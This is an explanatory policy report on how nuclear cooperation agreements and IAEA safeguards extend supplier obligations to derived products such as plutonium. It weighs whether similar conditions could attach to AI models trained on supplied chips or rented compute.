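# Obligations on products derived from supplied items, from nuclear material to trained models

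## What is an obligation on a derived product?

A state that exports nuclear material or equipment normally attaches conditions, such as a promise by the buyer to use the goods only for peaceful purposes or not to pass them on without consent. In the nuclear trade, such a condition is called an obligation. The buyer owes it to the supplier state, and it still applies to the item after delivery. Many obligations also cover derived products, meaning whatever the buyer makes from or with the goods. The standard example is plutonium produced in a supplied reactor, which the supplier's conditions cover even though the supplier never shipped any plutonium.

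Artificial intelligence has a roughly similar supply relationship. A company buys a cluster of several thousand advanced chips, or rents time on one, and uses it to train a model. The chips or the rented service is the supplied item, and the model is the derived product. The United States already puts conditions on the chips, but it is much less clear whether conditions could also apply to the model.

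A small case from Australia illustrates how an obligation on derived nuclear material works. In the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025), the US Department of Energy announced a plan to move 186 spent fuel assemblies from OPAL, a research reactor in New South Wales, to the La Hague plant in France. The fuel held about 425 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and about 4 kilograms of plutonium, which had formed in the fuel while the reactor ran. The department lists both as "U.S.-obligated". The French company Orano takes title to whatever the plant recovers, but the US obligation still applies. The plutonium has to go into fuel for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union, or else to disposal on terms acceptable to the United States.

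### Why the conditions follow the product

The derived product is usually more dangerous than the supplied item. A reactor vessel cannot be made into a bomb, but running a reactor produces plutonium. *Plutonium*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, states that a weapon requires about 10 kilograms of nearly pure plutonium-239, while a large power reactor discharges up to 290 kilograms of mixed plutonium a year. A supplier that controlled the reactor but not its output would miss the main danger.

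The point holds less strictly for AI. A model needs chips to run as well as to train, so whoever controls the chips keeps some power over the finished model. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, and those chips don't have to be the same ones or come from the same supplier.

Derived products can also outlast the supplied equipment and the supply agreements. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, while most of the US nuclear cooperation agreements listed in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) run for an initial 30 years. Finland plans to bury spent fuel containing Australian-obligated material in a permanent repository, according to the 2023–24 annual report of ASNO, Australia's safeguards office. The fuel will remain there long after the uranium contracts have lapsed. A trained model is a computer file and doesn't decay. A copy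 will work as well in ten years as it does today, but the chips that produced it will probably be scrap by then. If a condition covered only the equipment, a buyer could make the product, return the equipment and keep the product without any obligation.

Such an obligation burdens the recipient, which faces a foreign veto over something it made itself, perhaps from its own raw material. Japan, for example, sought one US approval after another from 1978 onwards to send its spent fuel abroad for reprocessing, until a new agreement in 1988 gave it 30 years' consent in advance.

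### Uranium, plutonium and safeguards

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and 99.3 percent uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to a few percent, but weapons designers want about 90 percent. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level, which is why suppliers are wary of selling enrichment plants.

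Plutonium comes from the other isotope, uranium-238. In a running reactor, a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which decays within days, through neptunium, into plutonium-239. According to the World Nuclear Association, well over half of the plutonium then fissions in the reactor and supplies about a third of its heat. The rest leaves in the spent fuel. A 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, a common type, discharges about 25 tonnes of spent fuel a year, a little over one percent of which is plutonium.

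At that stage the plutonium is inside intensely radioactive fuel and is of little use until reprocessing separates it chemically. A fuel plant can then mix it with depleted uranium and send it back into a reactor, where the uranium-238 breeds more plutonium. One delivery of supplied fuel can therefore lead to successive generations of plutonium, and the drafters of an obligation have to decide how many generations it covers.

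The World Nuclear Association argues that plutonium from ordinary power reactors is unsuitable for bombs, because long irradiation builds up plutonium-240, which emits neutrons and heat. But it concedes that such plutonium can be made to explode. As a precaution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes practically all plutonium as directly usable in explosives.

Heavy water can be used to produce plutonium without enriching uranium. Its hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, and it slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. Suppliers therefore class heavy-water plants as sensitive, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants.

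An obligation is a promise, and safeguards are one way to check whether the holder keeps it. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection, mostly by the IAEA, that detect diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. A promise can apply to material that is not under safeguards. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), governments declared about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, and only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards. The other 232 tonnes had no international inspection but were covered by undertakings against military use. Those undertakings are of various kinds, so the figure does not measure how much plutonium is under supplier obligations.

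### Weights, chips and computing power

The AI models now in wide use are very large mathematical functions. A model's weights are the numbers in the function that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on examples, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

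Some round numbers, not those of any actual model, help with the scale. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would then need

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish the training in about 17 days. At two bytes per weight, the trained model takes up 200 gigabytes, so this derived product fits on a portable drive even though the supplied chips fill a building.

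The developer need not own the data centre. Most large cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour, which US regulators have recently discussed as "remote access". The term generally means using chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology, according to the WilmerHale law firm alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The customer receives the results of the computation, which may include a trained model.

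Developers often start from an existing model. In fine-tuning, they take the parent model's weights and train them further, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. In distillation, they put a large number of questions to one model, the teacher, and train another, the student, to reproduce its answers. Distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, which ordinary paying customers can often get, whereas fine-tuning requires a copy of the parent's weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the copies.

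### Material, equipment, know-how

A product can descend from a supplied item in three ways, and the nuclear rules deal with all of them.

The simplest case is supplied fuel that turns into plutonium, because the plutonium forms from atoms the supplier delivered. With supplied equipment, however, a buyer can load its own uranium into a reactor and get plutonium that contains nothing the supplier ever owned. American law covers both cases with the phrase "produced through the use of".

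An obligation can also cover something built from supplied know-how, such as a centrifuge plant that a state builds from a foreign design with its own steel and workers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the common rules of a group of exporting governments, ask suppliers to seek a binding promise that any enrichment plant based on transferred technology will stay at or below 20 percent enrichment. A paragraph in an older text of the guidelines, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, went further. It required a recipient of sensitive plants or technology to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period, if the plant used the same or similar physical or chemical processes. The supplier therefore did not have to prove copying. The 2023 version omits that paragraph.

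The United States has also accepted such obligations as a recipient. The Congressional Research Service (2014) quotes an agreement under which foreign centrifuge technology entered the country for an enrichment plant. The agreement limits to peaceful, non-explosive purposes the technology, the special nuclear material (in US law, plutonium and enriched uranium) made with it, and any further such material made by using that material. These limits apply even if no uranium is supplied with the technology.

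The AI cases fall into the same classes, with some strain.

| Way of deriving | Nuclear case | AI case | What passes into the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| From supplied material | Supplied fuel becomes plutonium | Fine-tuning a supplied model | The original atoms or weights, altered |
| By supplied equipment | A supplied reactor irradiates the buyer's own uranium | Training on supplied chips or rented compute | Nothing of the equipment itself |
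| By supplied know-how | The buyer builds a plant to a transferred design | Distillation, or training by a supplied method | Information |

Training on chips is the closest match of the three. A chip, like a reactor, acts on the buyer's inputs and adds none of its own material to the product. Rented compute belongs in the same row, but the supplier keeps the machine and can switch it off, which no reactor vendor can do from abroad. Plutonium bears some marks of its origin. According to the World Nuclear Association, plutonium-239 makes up 80 percent of the plutonium from a British Magnox reactor after brief irradiation, but only about half of the plutonium from a pressurized-water reactor after long irradiation. It is not obvious that a set of weights bears any such mark of the chips used to train it.

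Fine-tuning resembles converting fuel in that the process starts with the parent itself. Unlike fuel, though, a parent model is not used up, so the same weights can go into a thousand fine-tunes at once. Distillation is harder to classify; I have grouped it with know-how because no weights change hands, but the student is trained on the teacher's answers, and a drafter could reasonably class those as a kind of raw material.

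### Who imposes the condition

An obligation also needs a legal basis, and the classic one is an agreement between states. US law requires a nuclear cooperation agreement before American firms can export reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel. This is called a 123 agreement, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets out its required contents. By signing it, the recipient government accepts the condition and agrees to enforce it at home. Two of these agreements cover the OPAL plutonium, one with Australia and one with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

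A supplier state can impose export controls without the recipient state's agreement. It forbids shipment without a licence, writes conditions into its rules and claims authority over the goods after they have left. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of chip exports, did this in an unusually direct way in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre anywhere that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can need new US authorization if their use changes.

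That reach is open to argument. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had pressed for a new statute on the subject. The condition also attaches to the hardware and what its operator does with it. The same rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Diffusion Rule had required export licences for the weights of the most advanced models as well as for chips.

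Private contract is the weakest basis and the most common one in AI. Cloud providers have terms of service, open-weight models come with licences, and some developers forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models. A contract can impose strict terms, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who obtains leaked weights has not agreed to any contract, although the developer may have other claims against them.

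Several questions determine whether a model could carry an obligation the way plutonium does. How do nuclear agreements word the clauses that cover what a supplied item produces? What happens to an obligation when supplied and other inputs mix, and when does it end? Did recipients keep to the conditions when they had something to lose by doing so? Has any government treated model weights as a product of supplied chips, and could an agreement between states bind models trained on such chips or in the cloud? An inspector would also need a way to show which hardware trained a model and whether one model descends from another. If distillation or retraining can break the link between two models, it is uncertain how much of the obligation could still be enforced.

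## How do nuclear agreements reach what a supplied item produces?

Section 123 a. of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine requirements that an agreement must contain before major nuclear trade with a country can begin. Each one covers more than the supplied items. In the table, "facilities" means reactors and plants such as enrichment or reprocessing plants.

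| No. | What the recipient must accept | Supplied items covered | Derived items covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards for as long as it holds the item | Nuclear materials and equipment | Special nuclear material used in them or produced through their use |
| 2 | IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, as a condition of further supply (non-nuclear-weapon states only) | All nuclear material | All nuclear material, whatever its origin |
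| 3 | No use in nuclear explosives or for any military purpose | Materials, equipment and sensitive nuclear technology | Special nuclear material produced through the use of any of these |
| 4 | Return on demand after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards (non-nuclear-weapon states only) | Materials and equipment | Special nuclear material produced through their use |
| 5 | No onward transfer without US consent | Materials, facilities and Restricted Data (secret nuclear data) | Special nuclear material produced through the use of the materials or facilities |
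| 6 | Adequate physical security | Materials | Special nuclear material used in or produced through the use of materials or facilities |
| 7 | No reprocessing or enrichment without US approval | Materials | Any material used in or produced through the use of materials or facilities |
| 8 | Storage of plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium only at approved sites | Those three materials | The same three, if recovered from supplied material or from material used in a supplied facility |
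| 9 | All of these requirements for whatever it makes with sensitive nuclear technology | Sensitive nuclear technology | Special nuclear material and facilities produced or built through its use |

Small differences in wording affect which requirements apply to a material. Suppose a country loads its own natural uranium into a supplied reactor. Natural uranium is not special nuclear material, so the safeguards guarantee in requirement 1 doesn't yet apply to it. But requirement 7 covers any "material used in" the reactor, so the country needs American approval to reprocess the uranium once it comes out. The plutonium that forms in the uranium is special nuclear material, and the rules on safeguards, peaceful use, return and onward transfer all apply to it.

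Unlike the other requirements, requirement 2 subjects all of a country's peaceful nuclear material to inspection, so inspectors don't have to work out where a given kilogram came from. Origin still determines whose permission the country needs to reprocess that material or send it abroad.

Most of these requirements date from 1978, when Congress rewrote this section of the law after India's 1974 nuclear test. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations* show that the 1978 law added six requirements, including those on return, reprocessing and supplied technology. It also kept, with amendments, the existing rules on peaceful use, onward transfer and physical security. The President may exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements on non-proliferation or security grounds, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. Without an exemption, an agreement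 can take effect unless Congress blocks it.

### The right to demand return

Under requirement 4, the United States can demand the return of supplied materials and equipment, and of special nuclear material produced through their use. This includes plutonium that has never been in the United States. A recipient that tests a bomb can therefore lose the plutonium made in a supplied reactor as well as the reactor.

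The right applies only if the recipient detonates a nuclear explosive device or terminates or abrogates an agreement for IAEA safeguards. The device need not contain any American material. A recipient that violates safeguards while leaving the agreement in place does not trigger the right. However, Kerr and Nikitin explain that the Act separately requires an end to nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that materially violates an IAEA safeguards agreement, unless the President waives the cut-off.

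An individual agreement can add grounds for demanding items back. The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates bars the country from enriching uranium or reprocessing on its territory. If the country does either, the United States may demand everything back, including produced material.

The statute does not specify who pays for the return or how to determine the quantity. The 2018 US-UK agreement, published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), requires the two governments to consult first and to determine the quantity jointly. The government that demanded the items must pay their fair market value after removing them.

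The United States did not have to include a return right in its agreement with Britain, because requirement 4 exempts nuclear-weapon states. The agreement nevertheless gives both countries that right, with a narrower trigger. A nuclear test counts only if the device used supplied material or material derived from supplied items. A British test using purely domestic plutonium would not count, so the United States would have to establish where the plutonium came from before using the right.

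### Consent to reprocessing

Requirement 7 is the most intrusive of the nine in ordinary operation. It applies even if the buyer obtained only the reactor from the United States and bought its fuel elsewhere. The buyer also needs American approval to make other changes "in form or content" to plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 percent or any irradiated material, such as converting plutonium oxide into metal.

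Section 131 of the Act sets out the approval process. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the Secretary of Energy must publish a finding that the arrangement is not "inimical to the common defense and security", report the reasons to two congressional committees and wait 15 days of continuous session. For a reprocessing plant that had not handled spent fuel before March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must also judge that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Their main consideration is whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb.

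The statute requires consent but does not limit how broadly the United States may give it. India received consent to reprocess in its agreement, on condition that it first build a new national reprocessing facility under IAEA safeguards. A July 2010 arrangement then set the procedures for two such facilities, and India would need another arrangement for any further plant that handles fuel from US-supplied reactors.

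Britain got a broader consent. In the agreement itself, the two governments approve reprocessing at any listed site. The only reprocessing site on the original list is Sellafield, with a licensed capacity of 2,550 tonnes of heavy metal a year. Britain can add a site by notifying the United States and giving some details about it, and the American reply is limited to confirming receipt. Although US law provides for a veto over reprocessing, under this agreement the United States can suspend its consent only if it has objective evidence of a serious threat to either country's security or a significant increase in the risk of proliferation, and it must first consult at cabinet level.

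### Plants that the recipient builds itself

Requirement 9 is meant for plants built with supplied know-how rather than supplied hardware. If the recipient uses transferred sensitive nuclear technology to build a facility or make special nuclear material, all the requirements apply to that facility or material.

Suppose the United States supplies a set of centrifuge designs. The recipient uses them to build a plant with its own steel and enriches its own uranium there. It burns the uranium in a reactor of its own design, and plutonium forms in the fuel. The obligations cover the plant, the enriched uranium and the plutonium, although nothing the United States shipped is physically present at any stage. They also cover a second plant built by the recipient from the same designs. Read literally, the clause extends the return right to a plant the recipient built at home.

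The clause covers only sensitive nuclear technology, which in US law relates to enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. American companies usually share ordinary reactor designs under Energy Department authorizations, which do not require a 123 agreement. A foreign reactor built from such a design, with no American parts or fuel, would fall outside requirement 9, though the authorization may carry its own conditions. The technology must also have been "transferred pursuant to" the agreement, so stolen or leaked designs probably would not qualify.

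Requirement 9 has had little use so far. The United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology directly to a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

### The parallel test for each export

An agreement makes trade possible, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license the exports. It applies a second set of conditions from section 127 of the Act, set out in the U.S. Code under *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*. These conditions resemble those in section 123 but are shorter and cover less of what a recipient produces.

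Sections 123 and 127 differ most clearly when a supplied reactor runs on another country's fuel. Section 123 requires the recipient to promise that it will get American consent before reprocessing that fuel. The licensing test in section 127 requires consent only for reprocessing exported material and special nuclear material produced through the use of *such material*. It does not cover the plutonium made in this reactor, which comes from an exported facility but not from exported material. The section's rule on onward transfer has the same gap.

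One likely reason is that Congress applied the export criteria to trade under existing agreements, in which partners had not necessarily promised the United States a veto over everything a supplied reactor produced.

Section 127 is also narrower on peaceful use. It prohibits nuclear explosives and research on them, but not "any other military purpose", so by itself it would not stop a recipient from using the material in a submarine reactor. It goes further than section 123 on know-how in one respect, because its ban on unapproved onward transfer expressly includes sensitive nuclear technology. Its counterpart to requirement 9 applies the other export conditions to nuclear material and equipment made with that technology.

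### From statute to clauses

The US-UK agreement, in force since the end of 2020, shows how negotiators turn the statute into working terms, mainly through definitions. "Equipment" is a short list that includes complete reactors, pressure vessels, control rod drive systems, primary coolant pumps and refuelling machines, and the two governments can add items in writing. A "component" is a part of such equipment or another item that the governments designate. A "major critical component" is any part or group of parts essential to running an enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water or plutonium-fuel plant.

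A transferred item on these lists comes under the agreement only after the recipient's authorities confirm in writing that the agreement applies to it. Each government keeps an inventory and reports it to the other on request, so both should know which reactors and materials can create obligations.

The clauses apply the causal phrase to different outputs. Those on storage and onward transfer cover special fissionable material, the IAEA's near-equivalent of special nuclear material. The peaceful-use clause covers any "material" produced through the use of supplied items, a term defined to include radioactive by-products. Under that wording, Britain could not use tritium in a warhead if it came from a reactor with American equipment, even though tritium is not special nuclear material and requirement 3 does not mention it.

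The agreement treats electricity in the opposite way. Its definition of military purposes includes naval propulsion and depleted-uranium munitions, but excludes power that a military base draws from a public network and medical isotopes for military hospitals. Without such exceptions, the two governments might have had to argue about whether a barracks could use power from a supplied reactor.

The agreement applies a version of requirement 9 to know-how. Any transfer of sensitive nuclear technology must come with a guarantee that plants, equipment and special fissionable material made with it will be subject to the rules on storage, onward transfer, reprocessing, security, peaceful use and safeguards. The return right is not on that list, so Britain would not have to hand over a plant it had built from American designs.

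### Supplier-group and IAEA rules

The IAEA dealt with derived material before Congress did. Its 1968 safeguards document, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, predates the system under which inspectors cover all the nuclear material in a country. The document applies safeguards to particular items and to what comes from them. It covers material produced in or by the use of safeguarded nuclear material, and material produced, processed or used in a facility supplied "wholly or substantially" under an IAEA project. It leaves the agency's Board of Governors to decide what counts as "substantially".

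INFCIRC/66 contains no general rule for copied plants. Governments added one in individual safeguards agreements during the 1970s, including the agreement for West Germany's nuclear sales to Brazil, which covered facilities built with transferred technological information. The older Nuclear Suppliers Group text described earlier went further by presuming, for an agreed period, that a similar plant was a copy. Section 123 has no such presumption, so if a recipient claimed to have designed its own centrifuge, the United States would have to show that its technology had contributed.

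The current supplier guidelines deal with derived items mainly when a recipient wants to pass them on. If a recipient exports listed nuclear goods that it made in a supplied facility, or using supplied equipment or technology, the new buyer should give the same assurances that the original supplier required. The recipient should also get the original supplier's consent before transferring an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant that is derived from a supplied plant of the same type. The guidelines are softer than American law on weapons-usable material. They encourage suppliers and recipients to agree on arrangements for reprocessing and storage, but do not require a veto in every case.

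The guidelines are also not legally binding. According to the Arms Control Association, since 2011 they have made the Additional Protocol a condition of supplying enrichment or reprocessing technology. The protocol is an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to a country's sites and information. Until a country has the protocol in place, a regional accounting arrangement can serve instead.

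### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

The agreement with Thailand, signed in January 2025, entered into force that July for 30 years. Kerr and Nikitin list it among the agreements in force and class none of them as exempt, so all nine requirements apply to it. The Euratom agreement's first 30 years ended in April 2026, but it provides for automatic five-year renewals, so its terms could continue without a new negotiation.

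Only Saudi Arabia's agreement departs from this pattern. The two countries' energy ministers signed it in July 2026, and it went to Congress on August 24. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on December 3, reports that the agreement is expected to enter into force later that month. The President did not exempt it from section 123, so it must meet that section's nine requirements.

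The Saudi agreement uses the consent right in a new way. Uranium supplied under the agreement or produced by supplied equipment "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", after a joint study that will take two years. A Saudi plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent, and to as much as 20 percent after a further study. The United States has therefore kept its veto over enrichment but has set out how it could waive it. The UAE agreement, by contrast, rules out enrichment altogether.

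The Trump administration also dropped its demand for the Additional Protocol. In its place, a bilateral agreement gives IAEA inspectors short-notice access to "covered sites" where US-Saudi cooperation takes place. This is closer to the item-by-item approach of INFCIRC/66, although Saudi Arabia's ordinary IAEA safeguards still apply. In its assessment for Congress, the administration calls the terms strong. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, says the arrangement would do little to reveal undeclared activity elsewhere in the country.

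One option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. Davenport (2026) notes in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that it is unclear how the United States would stop information from leaking. If Saudi engineers learned the technology informally and later built their own plant, Saudi Arabia could argue that no technology had been transferred under the agreement and that requirement 9 did not apply. Two confidential side letters to the deal may contain further terms on enrichment.

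### What counts as "use"?

The statute gives no reason for using a causal phrase, but the practical advantages are fairly clear. A supplier can list what it exports, but it can't foresee every form the output will take over several decades, as plutonium passes from spent fuel to nitrate solution, oxide powder and new fuel. If the law listed products by form, a recipient might escape an obligation by converting the product in a routine chemical step. A rule based on ownership or physical content would also miss material that a supplied reactor made from the buyer's own uranium.

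The phrase works because the drafters applied it only to a defined class of output. Special nuclear material is a narrow category, and all of it matters for weapons. Without that limit, an obligation could extend to aluminium smelted with a reactor's electricity, and then to anything made from that aluminium. Chips have far more varied outputs than reactors, so anyone who borrowed the phrase for AI would need an equally clear definition of the models it covered.

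Neither section 123 nor section 127 states how much a supplied item must contribute to producing a material before obligations apply to that material. A reactor contains thousands of parts from many suppliers, and most of those parts contribute in some way to the plutonium it makes. American law partly avoids the problem by regulating minor items differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license some lesser equipment under section 109 of the Act. For those licences, Kerr and Nikitin describe conditions on the exported items but mention none on what those items help produce. Dual-use goods, such as machine tools that a reactor builder might buy, come under Commerce Department controls and need no 123 agreement.

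The US-UK agreement is more specific. An ordinary component triggers the rules on reprocessing, security, peaceful use and safeguards, but not those on storage or onward transfer. A primary coolant pump counts as equipment and triggers all of these rules. If fuel is the only supplied item used to produce plutonium, the storage, transfer and reprocessing rights apply in proportion to the supplied share of the fuel. Equipment has no such proportional rule. Once Britain has accepted an American coolant pump under the agreement, that one pump can place all the reactor's plutonium under obligation for as long as the pump is in use.

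## What happens when inputs are mixed, and when does the obligation end?

Power companies often buy uranium from several countries and load it into the same reactor. The plutonium that forms comes partly from each supplier's uranium, but section 123 has no formula for dividing it among the suppliers. Negotiators have instead dealt with this in agreed minutes, which are notes attached to an agreement that have the same legal force as its main text.

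### Supplied fuel and the proportional rule

When fuel is the only supplied item, the proportional rule in the US-UK minute, in the text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, sets the supplier's share of the plutonium. The share is "the ratio of transferred material used in the production" to all the material used, "and similarly for subsequent generations". As a formula:

obligated plutonium = plutonium produced × (supplied fuel used ÷ all fuel used)

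Suppose a British reactor discharges 20 tonnes of spent fuel containing 200 kilograms of plutonium, and 5 of the 20 tonnes came from the United States. The amount of plutonium obligated to the United States is 200 × 5/20 = 50 kilograms. If the United States had supplied the reactor, its rights would cover all 200 kilograms, even if none of the fuel was American.

The 50 kilograms is an entry in an account and cannot be traced to particular atoms. The agreement applies the principles of "fungibility, equivalence, and proportionality" to nuclear material but does not define them. In the nuclear trade, fungibility usually means that equal amounts of the same material are interchangeable. Equivalence prevents an operator from moving an obligation onto lower-grade material. Under proportionality, the products of a mixed batch have the same obligated share as the batch. Each government keeps the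 running balances in its national accounting system.

The basis for the ratio is less clear. The minute refers to the "total amount of material", which suggests weight, but two fuels of equal weight can hold different amounts of uranium-235. If the 5 American tonnes were enriched to 4.5 percent and the other 15 to 3 percent, the American fuel would contain 225 of the 675 kilograms of uranium-235, or one third. Counting by uranium-235 would then put about 67 kilograms of plutonium under obligation. Either method has a physical justification. The plutonium forms from uranium-238, which makes up most of the weight, but the neutrons that produce it come largely from uranium-235. The agreement leaves the detailed accounting rules to a separate administrative arrangement.

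The IAEA chose fissile content as the measure for its older, item-by-item safeguards. *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), known as INFCIRC/66, uses the ratio of fissionable isotopes in the safeguarded fuel to all fissionable isotopes in the reactor. The ratio must be recalculated whenever the operator changes the load. If it is below 0.3, safeguards apply to that fraction of the plutonium produced in the reactor. If it is 0.3 or higher, they apply to all of it.

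The table assumes that all the fuel has the same enrichment, that the reactor produces 200 kilograms of plutonium, and that whatever the supplier provided is under safeguards.

| What the supplier provided | Plutonium under the US-UK storage, transfer and reprocessing rights | Plutonium under the 1968 IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 tonnes of fuel | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| 6 of 20 tonnes of fuel | 60 kg | 200 kg |
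| The reactor, but no fuel | 200 kg | 200 kg |

A sixth tonne of supplied fuel adds 10 kilograms to the supplier's account but brings another 150 kilograms under inspection. The IAEA document does not explain the threshold. The reason may be practical, since inspectors who have to account for a third of a mixed stock must look at most of it anyway. The threshold matters to few countries today because most non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

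The clause that sets the US-UK ratio doesn't mention peaceful use. On a strict reading, Britain would have to keep all 200 kilograms out of weapons, because the American fuel helped sustain the chain reaction that produced every kilogram. Britain could reply that the agreement applies proportionality to nuclear material generally, so the promise covers only 50 kilograms. I think the second reading is closer to how the trade works, but the published text doesn't settle the question.

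### Plutonium from plutonium

Now suppose Britain separates the 200 kilograms of plutonium and blends it with 2,300 kilograms of its own depleted uranium. This makes 2.5 tonnes of mixed-oxide fuel, which goes into a second reactor that also has no American equipment. Suppose, in round numbers, that the spent fuel contains 140 kilograms of plutonium, with 110 left over from the original 200 and 30 newly formed from the depleted uranium.

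The leftover plutonium keeps its one-quarter share, so 27.5 kilograms of it are obligated. For the new plutonium, the minute repeats the rule "similarly", and the natural reading is that the obligated plutonium in the fresh fuel takes the place of the supplied fuel in the formula. There are again two ways to count:

- If only the plutonium in the fuel counts, the share is 50/200, and 7.5 kilograms of the new plutonium are obligated. The total is 35 kilograms, still a quarter of the 140.
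- If the weight of all the nuclear material counts, the share is 50/2,500, or 2 percent, and only 0.6 kilograms of the new plutonium are obligated. The total is 28.1 kilograms.

The obligated share of new plutonium shrinks further if the operator mixes in unobligated fuel. If recycled fuel makes up a quarter of each load, the obligated share is 1/4 in the first generation, 1/16 in the second and 1/64 in the third. If each generation produced 200 kilograms of new plutonium, the obligated amounts would be 50, 12.5 and about 3 kilograms.

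The minute sets no minimum amount below which the obligation ends. But the 1968 IAEA system, at a country's request, exempts up to 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, and the plutonium from any reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year. The 1-kilogram limit applies to the whole country at any one time, so a government can't use it to exempt a stockpile bit by bit.

The obligated share can also rise again. If Britain loads the recycled plutonium into a reactor that the United States supplied, everything produced there comes under the American rights, whatever the history of the fuel.

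The reverse case is harder. Suppose plutonium from an American-supplied reactor goes into a British-built one together with British fuel. The proportional rule excludes plutonium produced through the use of supplied equipment. The United States could argue that the new plutonium derives from its reactor and is fully obligated, while Britain could argue that only the second reactor counts. On the American reading, an obligation that began with equipment would never shrink, however much British fuel was added.

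Under the IAEA's 1968 rule, material produced from safeguarded material is itself safeguarded. The rule therefore applies to whatever that material produces in turn, with no limit on the number of generations. Some later safeguards agreements explicitly mention subsequent generations, presumably to remove any doubt.

### Why equipment binds the whole output

Neither the US-UK minute nor the IAEA document divides the output of a supplied reactor. The IAEA's 0.3 rule can be used only when the fuel is the sole reason safeguards apply.

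One reason for treating equipment differently is that fuel contributions can be added up in tonnes. An operator that has 15 of the 20 tonnes it needs can usually buy the other 5 elsewhere. A reactor's contribution has no comparable unit. Calculating a ratio for equipment would mean comparing a pressure vessel with a control rod drive by price, weight or importance, and the two governments would probably never agree on the result.

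There is also a commercial reason. If 5 tonnes of American fuel put all 200 kilograms under American control, utilities would have a strong motive to buy elsewhere. Several fuel suppliers could also each claim the whole output. There are fewer reactor vendors, and a utility is committed to its choice for several decades, so it has less chance to shop around for lighter terms.

The physics only partly supports the distinction. A reactor needs a minimum amount of fissile material to sustain a chain reaction, and if it would fall short without the 5 supplied tonnes, they are as indispensable as the pressure vessel. The coolant pump is easier to replace than either, yet supplying it places the entire output under obligation. The rule is largely a convention, but officials can apply it by checking a list of supplied equipment. Rules for a model trained partly on supplied chips would similarly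 have to apply the obligation either to the whole model or in proportion to those chips' share of the training compute.

Obligations can also overlap. If the United States supplied the reactor and Australia a quarter of the fuel, all 200 kilograms of plutonium would be US-obligated and 50 could also be Australian-obligated. An operator might need both countries' permission to reprocess those 50 kilograms. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, the United States and the United Kingdom can agree to let the other supplier exercise the overlapping rights over storage, transfer and reprocessing.

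### How an obligation ends

The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives three main grounds for ending safeguards on nuclear material. The agency must determine that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is unusable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The same grounds apply under the 1968 system and the comprehensive agreements that replaced it in most countries.

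Consumption mostly means fission, which accounts for most of the 90 kilograms of original plutonium that disappeared in the second reactor above. Blending obligated plutonium with other plutonium doesn't meet the test for dilution, because the mixture remains usable, but a trace of plutonium in a large volume of waste might meet it.

Whether material is irrecoverable depends partly on technology and cost, which can change. A country with the Additional Protocol must therefore keep the IAEA informed of the location and any further processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, even after safeguards on the waste have ended. Buried spent fuel is a difficult case because someone could dig it up and separate the plutonium.

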